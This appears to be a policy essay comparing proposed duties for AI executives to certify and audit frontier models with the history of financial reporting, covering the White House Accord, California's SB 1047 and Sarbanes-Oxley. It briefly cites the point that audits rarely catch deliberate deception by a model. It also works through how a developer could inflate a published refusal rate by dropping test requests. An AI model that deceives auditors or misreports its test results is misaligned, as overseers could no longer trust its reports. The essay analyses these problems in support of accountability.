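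On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers closely follow how a public company controls its accounts.

| Layer in the Accord | Counterpart in financial reporting |
|---|---|
| Internal controls over AI | Internal control over financial reporting |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Internal auditors |
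| An outside auditor | The independent accounting firm |
| A committee of the board | The audit committee |

The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding, as the Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported. Critics pointed out that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. Those gaps matter because the outside auditor is the only one of the four layers that the company does not staff itself. A developer could appoint a consultancy founded by its former employees and dependent on it for most of its income, and still claim to have complied. Illinois, by contrast, bans financial interests and fees that depend on the result. Developers covered by the Illinois Act will have to meet those conditions from 2028 whatever the Accord means, and they may well use one audit for both.

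The executives signed the Accord, but it is a promise about what their companies would do, and it is very hard to break because it sets no deadline or measure. A prosecutor can compare a certificate with the evidence because it states what a company has already done.

### Bills in Congress and other states

A discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act", from one Republican and one Democrat in Congress, would go further than the Accord. According to DLA Piper (2026), the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organisations, and large frontier developers would have to hire them for audits. This would combine Illinois's audit duty with California's approval of auditors and add federal oversight. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme. Other federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act, a draft bill from Anthropic, and an outline by Representatives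 Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer.

The state laws are becoming a common minimum. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The three laws already in place share nearly identical definitions and enforcement rules, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A developer can write one framework for all three states. The states agree on which subjects a framework must cover, but they leave the tests and limits to each company.

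## Can a certification duty come before the standards it relies on?

The state laws require developers to write down what they do about severe risks, but each developer decides how much is enough. A legislature that wanted an executive to vouch for more than that could wait for testers to agree on common measures. It could also require the signature now and hope that the standards follow, and accounting has tried both approaches.

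| Duty | What it relied on | When that existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1933: officers, directors and accountants become liable for false accounts in a securities offering | Accounting principles and auditing standards | Five principles in 1933, the first accounting bulletins in 1939, written auditing standards in 1947–49 |
| 1977: companies must have adequate internal accounting controls | A way to tell whether controls are adequate | A definition in 1972, the COSO framework in 1992 |
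| 1991: larger banks must report on their controls | The same | The COSO framework in 1992, before the first reports |
| 2002: chief executives and finance chiefs certify each report | Materiality, GAAP and auditing standards | Decades earlier, though disclosure controls had no standard |
| 2002: managers and auditors report on controls | Criteria, and a method of testing against them | Criteria in 1992, the auditors' method in 2004, the managers' guidance in 2007 |

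Congress imposed most of these duties before anyone had finished the standard. It came fifteen years after the 1977 Act but only nine months after the duty on banks. Each time, Congress could borrow words that accountants already used.

GAAP was old by the time of the officers' certificate of 2002, but executives had signed under threat of criminal penalties before GAAP existed. From 1933, officers signed registration statements and could go to prison for lying wilfully, at a time when accountants agreed on little beyond five principles. That signature was easier to give than the 2002 certificate, though, because an officer signed only when the company offered securities.

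### Seventy years of British audits

Britain went much longer without standards. An Act of 1844 made companies appoint auditors, who were often shareholders with no training in accounts. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856, then in 1900 made an annual audit compulsory for every registered company. It did not generally require auditors to be professionally qualified until the late 1940s. The accounting profession set up a committee to write accounting standards only in 1970.

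In the meantime, auditors judged accounts mostly by custom. The Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, a shipping group, lost money on its trading in the 1920s but reported profits by drawing on secret reserves built up in better years. The only hint shareholders got was a phrase in the accounts about an adjustment of taxation reserves. In 1931 prosecutors charged the chairman, Lord Kylsant, and the auditor, Harold Morland, over the accounts. Leading accountants testified that companies commonly used reserves this way, and the jury acquitted both men on that charge, though Kylsant went to prison over a misleading prospectus. Custom seems to have been a good defence in 1931, but the American judges in the Simon case later refused to treat expert evidence about custom as conclusive.

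Custom also gave companies wide discretion over the profits they reported. In 1967 Associated Electrical Industries, an engineering company fighting a takeover, forecast a profit of £10 million for a year that had only weeks left. Its rival GEC bought it, and the accounts for the same year showed a loss of £4.5 million. The accountants who examined the £14.5 million difference attributed about two-thirds of it to judgement. The embarrassment helped lead to the committee's creation in 1970.

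So a legal duty to have accounts audited can last for generations without standards, and it doesn't reliably produce them. British shareholders benefited from having an outsider look at the books, but they did not get profit figures they could compare.

### Audits that nobody ordered

American companies bought audits before any federal law required them. The economist George Benston later calculated that 82 per cent of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange had CPA audits in 1926, and 94 per cent in 1934. Congress could require an independent accountant's certificate in the Securities Act of 1933 because many accountants were already selling them. The Act added liability and also covered companies that had chosen not to be audited, for which the requirement was probably most useful.

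This weakens the claim that nobody will pay for outside checks until the law forces them to. It also makes 1933 a poor precedent for AI, where few outside evaluators exist. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described the market as a handful of specialist private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, plus a few government bodies. A few developers took part voluntarily, and the evaluators depended on those developers' goodwill for access.

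### The case for signing first

Supporters of an early duty argue that standards don't mature until somebody needs them. Their best evidence is the COSO framework, which most companies ignored for a decade and nearly all adopted once section 404 required them to name a framework. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from consumer product testing laboratories. Enough demand eventually produced qualified testers, and it often took a legal mandate to get every manufacturer to take part.

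The 1977 Act is a problem for this argument because it made weak controls illegal, yet companies had no accepted way to judge them for another fifteen years. The Act did not require a public statement by a set date. A company could break it without the public finding out, whereas a finance chief with a section 404 report due in March had to find out what "effective" meant by then. If that explains the delay, a certification duty should do more to create standards than a general duty to be safe.

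A duty also gives a regulator something to delegate. Because Congress had given the SEC power over company accounts, it could tell accountants to agree on principles or it would write them itself. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, gives an international example. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for a quarter of a century it was what he calls "a club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 it became independent of the industry that funded it, with full-time members who left their firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

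Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses this history to argue for a private standard-setter for AI. He thinks a federal AI agency would answer to the White House, because the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026 left the President in control of every agency except the Federal Reserve. He may be right about that, but the London committee reformed itself because it wanted a government agency's recognition. A private AI standards body would also need an authority whose recognition was worth having, and in the United States that would probably be one of the agencies he distrusts.

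Waiting for standards also has a downside. After the SEC dropped its plan for control reports in 1980, investors in most companies waited until 2004 to get them. Governor Newsom conceded the danger of waiting even as he vetoed SB 1047, writing in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

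The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would avoid the problem by making developers strictly liable. Developers would pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were, as companies that use explosives do. Courts would not need a standard of reasonable care, and victims would not have to prove negligence from records that only the developer holds. But executives would have no reason to certify anything, and the policy relies on the threat of damages that a developer might be unable to pay after a catastrophe.

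### The case against

Opponents' first objection is cost. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained in 2024 that SB 1047 would require substantial upfront investment. Large companies spent more than double their own forecasts in the first year of section 404, which is a fair warning. But most of that money went on documenting and testing controls, and the officers' signatures cost little. Frontier developers can also afford more than the small companies that section 404 hurt. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an outside audit at their second level would start at $1 million. That would add 1 per cent to a $100 million training cost, or perhaps 2 or 3 per cent if their estimate is as wrong as the companies' forecasts were.

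A more serious objection is that nobody can yet measure what the executive would vouch for. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a proposed federal framework because it "relies on measurement and definitions that do not exist". No agreed tests exist for loss of control, or even for cyberattack ability. The framework also left "severe risk" undefined, although its liability provisions depended on the term. The government's AI standards centre would develop the tests later, together with the companies it was measuring. The think tank worried most that the framework would cancel state AI laws quickly and replace them slowly.

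That is a strong argument against repealing a working law before its replacement is ready. It is a weaker argument against adding a duty where none exists, provided the duty covers only things people can already check. In 1933, for example, accountants could tell whether a company had counted a sale that never took place, even though they could not say what a factory was worth.

Rules written into law early can also be hard to change. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* warns that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. For example, the wording of the 1977 Act still follows the accountants' 1972 definition. Accounting principles were easier to update because Congress gave the SEC power over them instead of writing them into the securities laws. The Institute and then the FASB could therefore keep changing the rules while the duty stayed the same.

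The last worry is that a signature may certify very little. Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing, whose employees approved parts of its aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the parts of the 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the employees doing this work reported undue pressure from managers, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised a safety concern. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Aviation already had detailed published standards for almost everything, so the case supports having an outsider check the signature, but it gives no reason to think that waiting for better standards would make signers honest.

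### SB 1047 and the penalty of perjury

California came closer than any other government to making an AI executive sign first. SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, made developers of the largest models follow a written safety protocol. In the text that California State Assembly staff analysed in June 2024, each developer also had to file an annual certificate of compliance "under penalty of perjury", signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate had to include:

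- the critical harms, such as mass casualties, that the model might reasonably cause or enable;
- the risk that the company's own protocol would not be enough to prevent them;
- how the signing officer had checked compliance, including what he or she had read, which tests supported the certificate and which outsiders could confirm it;
- from 2028, a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

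The standards would come later, when a new Frontier Model Division wrote guidance and accredited auditors. Until then, the officer would certify, among other things, that the protocol gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. Financial auditors use the same phrase, but they know roughly what it requires because they have volumes of standards on how much evidence is enough. The bill specified only that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty.

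Critics attacked the criminal penalty, and the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that this was wrong because a person commits perjury in California only by wilfully stating something they know to be false. Wiener also replied that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions are not perjury. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often, though some people worried about what an ambitious prosecutor might try.

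Wiener's reply mostly answers the complaint about fair notice, at least for criminal law, since few executives could claim surprise at a conviction for a statement they knew was false. But the knowledge requirement also made the penalty nearly useless for the most important parts of the certificate, which were forecasts. If an officer wrote that a model was unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer believed otherwise. The penalty was better suited to statements about how the officer had checked, because whether she had read the test reports was a matter of fact.

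The bill changed a good deal in August 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, summarizes the amendments, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gives the final text.

| | June 2024 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer signs | Certificate of compliance | Statement of compliance |
| Penalty for a knowing lie | Perjury | Existing civil penalties for false documents |
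| Level of care | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Who issues guidance | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency |
| Outside audit | From 2028, by an accredited auditor | From 2026, "consistent with best practices for auditors" |
| When the state can seek civil penalties | After any violation | After harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

Brookings thinks the loss of the perjury penalty mattered little because convictions are rare, and that the last change in the table was the most significant. Anthropic had asked for that change. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the company's letter of 23 July proposed holding developers responsible for causing catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Like the Future of Life Institute's position, this puts the main penalty after the event, though Anthropic did not ask for strict liability.

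When the drafters changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", they adopted a standard that courts had applied for centuries to everything from carriages to surgery, and that did not depend on AI testers agreeing about anything. The final text listed factors for courts to consider, including whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of its rivals. Courts could have used such comparisons to build up a standard of customary practice, much as accountants did with "generally accepted". That standard would have shared the weakness of the Royal Mail case, because a lax developer would have looked normal if its rivals were lax too.

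The amendments also moved the audits two years earlier and abolished the auditors' planned accrediting body. The existing agency would have had little more than a year to work out how to regulate the auditors. This sequencing problem came from a compromise with industry, not from impatient safety campaigners. The final bill still required an officer's signature, but with no threat of prison. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and complained that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used.

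### Sarbanes-Oxley for AI

Others have proposed copying the 2002 Act more directly. The US telecommunications agency NTIA collected suggestions on AI accountability, and NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) describes two that clearly resemble parts of the Act. In one, public companies working on AI would assess their controls over AI risk every year and have auditors attest to the assessment, as under section 404. In the other, boards like the PCAOB would train the auditors and assess their qualifications. PwC, which would expect to sell such audits, recommended financial reporting to policymakers as the "gold standard". A duty limited to public companies would not have covered OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both privately owned at the time.

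*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, goes further, proposing personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It argues that AI companies resemble companies before Enron, since they report on themselves and their executives face no personal liability for misrepresentation. The diagnosis is largely fair. But in 2002 all four provisions relied on GAAP, and none of them would define what a fair account of a model's safety contains.

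Brundage and colleagues draw more cautious lessons from financial auditing. They treat the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits, as the counterpart of the financial statements, and the developer's safety and security measures as its internal controls. Their other lessons are mostly about what auditors got wrong:

- Audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. An AI audit should therefore either exclude some kinds of deception openly or pay for unusually deep access.
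- Companies learn to satisfy a checklist, so auditors need room for judgement about larger risks.
- Standards lag behind innovation, and AI standards should adapt faster than accounting rules did.

Their most useful point is that an audit can start before a common standard exists. An auditor can check a company against its own policies, the law, or good practice elsewhere. This partly answers Gadinis's question about what California's newly registered auditors would inspect against, though not for a company whose policies are vague.

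Fathom, a non-profit, wanted to reward companies for certification rather than require it. It backed California's SB 813, which would have let companies choose to have outside panels certify their AI. After the bill stalled in 2025, Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman said a new version would change the legal protection for companies that took part, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The 2026 law offers a small reward, because an audit is not conclusive in court. A larger reward would have been risky while auditors choose their own tests, because companies would have had an incentive to pick an auditor with easy tests.

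### What the early duties had going for them

The accounting duties that came before their standards had support that an AI duty would mostly lack, including a licensed profession. By 1933 every state licensed accountants, who had reputations to protect and could lose their licences. California's register of AI auditors is only a first step toward such a profession.

Another was a body to which the regulator could delegate the details. The SEC relied on the Institute, and AI has possible equivalents. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, according to the National Law Review. King & Spalding, a law firm, notes reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed with the industry a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA. But under the Accord, the companies that must meet the standards would also write them. The Institute was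 hardly neutral, since clients paid its members' fees, but the rules it wrote measured the clients' profits, not its members'.

The early duties also left room for revision. AI developers have plenty of room, arguably too much, because a developer can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes. An executive could certify compliance in January with a promise the company had weakened in December. The certificate would have to name the version of the framework and list what had changed since the previous certificate.

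Qualified wording also helped officers certify. The law let officers in 1933 rely on reasonable investigation, and officers in 2002 certified the accounts based on their knowledge. A legislature can copy this wording immediately because it requires no institution. However, it weakens the certificate by protecting an executive who was misled by the company's own model.

### Three statements an executive might sign

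How much of a standard a certification needs depends on what it states. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, and the law requires its chief executive to sign one of three statements about it the following January.

| Statement | What it needs | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our published safety claims are true" | Records behind each claim, a test of which errors matter, and a list of what the company must disclose | Records, yes. The other two only in part |
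| "We followed our framework" | A framework precise enough to break, and controls that report breaches to the top | At some developers, for some promises |
| "The remaining risk is acceptable" | A way to measure the risk, and a limit that someone else has set | No |

The company reports in its system card that the model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests in testing. The log shows that engineers sent it 620 requests and then dropped 120 as badly worded. The model refused 490 of the remaining 500, or 98 per cent, but only 50 of the dropped ones, so it refused 87 per cent of all 620. The published figure is accurate for the requests the engineers kept, and it is misleading unless the card mentions the others. Anyone with the log can see this without a theory of AI safety. But there is no settled view of whose judgement decides whether the omission is material, and no rule requires the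 company to publish a figure next year. Securities law solved the second problem with forms that list what a company must disclose.

In its framework, the company promised to repeat its biological weapons tests every six months and after "any major gain in capability". It ran them in January and then in September, two months late. In October an update made the model much better at chemistry. The team did not consider this a major gain, so nobody repeated the tests. A court could rule on the late test from the two dates, but it would hear experts disagree about whether the October gain was major. SB 1047 addressed this problem well by requiring each protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. The executive would also need some way to learn about the late test, as a finance chief does through disclosure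 controls.

The statement about acceptable risk is different in kind. Suppose one honest executive puts the chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The company's chance of avoiding one for ten years is 99 per cent if the first is right and 99.9 per cent if the second is. Ten years without a catastrophe would give a court almost no evidence about which executive was right, and even a catastrophe would not prove that either had lied. There is also no common limit to compare the figures with.

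A legislature could still ask for the third statement as an opinion. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how the company reached it. An AI executive could likewise certify that she believes the risk is acceptable, and list the tests she read, the staff who disagreed and the questions nobody could answer. A regulator could check that list against her emails and calendar, though an accurate list would not make her right about the risk.
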